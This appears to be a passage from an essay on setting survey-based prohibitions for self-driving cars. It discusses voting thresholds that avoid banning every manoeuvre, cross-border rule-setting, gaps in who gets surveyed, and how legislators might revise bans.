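Even reasonable prohibitions can be impossible to combine. A self-driving car waiting at a red light with an ambulance behind it could stay put, enter the crossing against the light, or mount the pavement at walking pace. If three people each forbid two of these options and allow a different one, the car cannot obey all three people.

| Person | Stay put | Enter on red | Mount the pavement |
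|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
| Ben | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| Carol | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Share who forbid it | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Even if each person permits the car at least one manoeuvre, a law that bans whatever at least two-thirds of people forbid can leave it with no permitted manoeuvre.

A higher threshold prevents this. Suppose n people judge k manoeuvres, and everyone allows at least one. Each person then forbids at most k − 1, so together they issue at most n(k − 1) prohibitions. Dividing by k gives an average of at most n(k − 1)/k prohibitions per manoeuvre. At least one manoeuvre must be at or below the average, so the share of people who forbid it is no more than (k − 1)/k. If the law bans a manoeuvre only when a share t or more forbid it, one is certain to survive provided that:

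t > (k − 1)/k

No lower threshold gives this guarantee. If the population splits into k equal groups that each allow a single, different manoeuvre, exactly (k − 1)/k of people forbid each manoeuvre, so the law bans them all.

| Number of manoeuvres | Threshold must be above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 66.7% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

An 80% threshold is therefore safe for four manoeuvres but can fail with five. A planner may compare hundreds of paths, but most are small variations on a few manoeuvres, and real opinions seldom split evenly, so a lower threshold would usually work. With ten manoeuvres, a threshold high enough to be certain of working might force the law to permit one that 90% of people forbid. If people agreed about bans as weakly as Gros and colleagues' participants did in their choices (an alpha of 0.29), few bans would reach such a threshold.

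No agreement threshold prevents rules from conflicting if respondents judge each rule separately. Asha, Ben and Carol might all agree that a car must never block an ambulance, never enter a crossing on red and never mount the pavement, because nobody has shown them a junction where a car is stopped at a red light with an ambulance behind it. There, the three unanimously supported rules would together forbid everything the car could do. A survey should therefore also present whole situations and require people to allow at least one manoeuvre in each. Otherwise the planner's designer has to decide which rule to relax.

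A default manoeuvre avoids the deadlock but favours someone. Hölzer proposes that vehicles facing a crash should brake instead of swerving, because swerving adds dangers that the car cannot predict well. UN Regulation No. 157 already allows a swerve only if it is at least as safe as braking, does not cause another collision, and does not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake harder than it can manage. In the ambulance case, the cautious default would be to stay put, which would favour Ben because only he allows it.

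### Whose public counts

A car registered in one country can endanger people in another. If the case for public control rests on exposure to risk, the people who use the roads where the car is driven should decide, not those who live where it was built or bought. Present law takes a similar approach. Financier Worldwide's *The road to autonomous vehicles in Europe* reports that, under a new article of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an automated system can satisfy the requirement for a driver if it complies with domestic technical rules, domestic law on operation and any applicable international rules.

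Pooling several countries' answers could override this principle. Suppose a country of 10 million people and one of 80 million both adopt any ban that at least 80% of their combined population supports. If 90% of people in the small country and 60% in the large one support a ban, combined support is 63% and the ban fails in both. If 50% in the small country and 85% in the large one support it, combined support is 81%, and the small country gets a ban that half its people do not support.

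Separate national rules avoid this, but Hölzer asks whether manufacturers would then need a version of the software for each country. Cars can easily switch speed limits at a border, but switching prohibitions is riskier because each set needs its own tests. A shared minimum set of rules with national additions might be manageable. Paulo and Kirchmair propose using regional human rights as the reference point when the evidence on preferences comes from only one region.

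National surveys also miss some of the people at risk. Children walk and cycle on the same roads but seldom answer questionnaires, and visitors from abroad are not included. The Moral Machine survey was global, but so few people in African countries took part that it produced no distinct African cluster, which makes its results a poor basis for rules there.

### A fixed rule that people can change

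A prohibition can bind a vehicle absolutely even if society can later change it. A country can forbid its police to use torture in any circumstances, and its parliament can still amend the law. Similarly, a car could be required to obey a ban regardless of delay, with neither its passenger nor its manufacturer allowed to remove the ban, while legislators could revise it at set intervals.

The procedure for revising bans needs some stability. Suppose a ban applies whenever a yearly survey of 1,000 people finds at least 80% support. If true support stayed at exactly 80%, about half the surveys would find less by chance, and the ban would come and go. Legislators could instead require 80% support to adopt a ban and repeal it only when support falls below 60%. A ban with 65% support would then stay in force although it could no longer pass, which may be acceptable because it makes the cars more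 predictable.

Savulescu and colleagues want regulators to collect vehicles' decisions on the road and audit them against moral theories. Regulators might find that a ban on mounting the pavement had delayed 40 ambulances in a year, and this would be a good reason to reconsider the ban. But if legislators lifted bans whenever obeying them became too burdensome, each ban would in effect be a soft constraint, weighed against other goals but more slowly. Legislators could reduce this risk by stating in advance what would justify a change. They could accept evidence that survey respondents had misunderstood the rule, or that it endangered people the respondents had not thought of, but rule out shorter journeys and cheaper fares as reasons.
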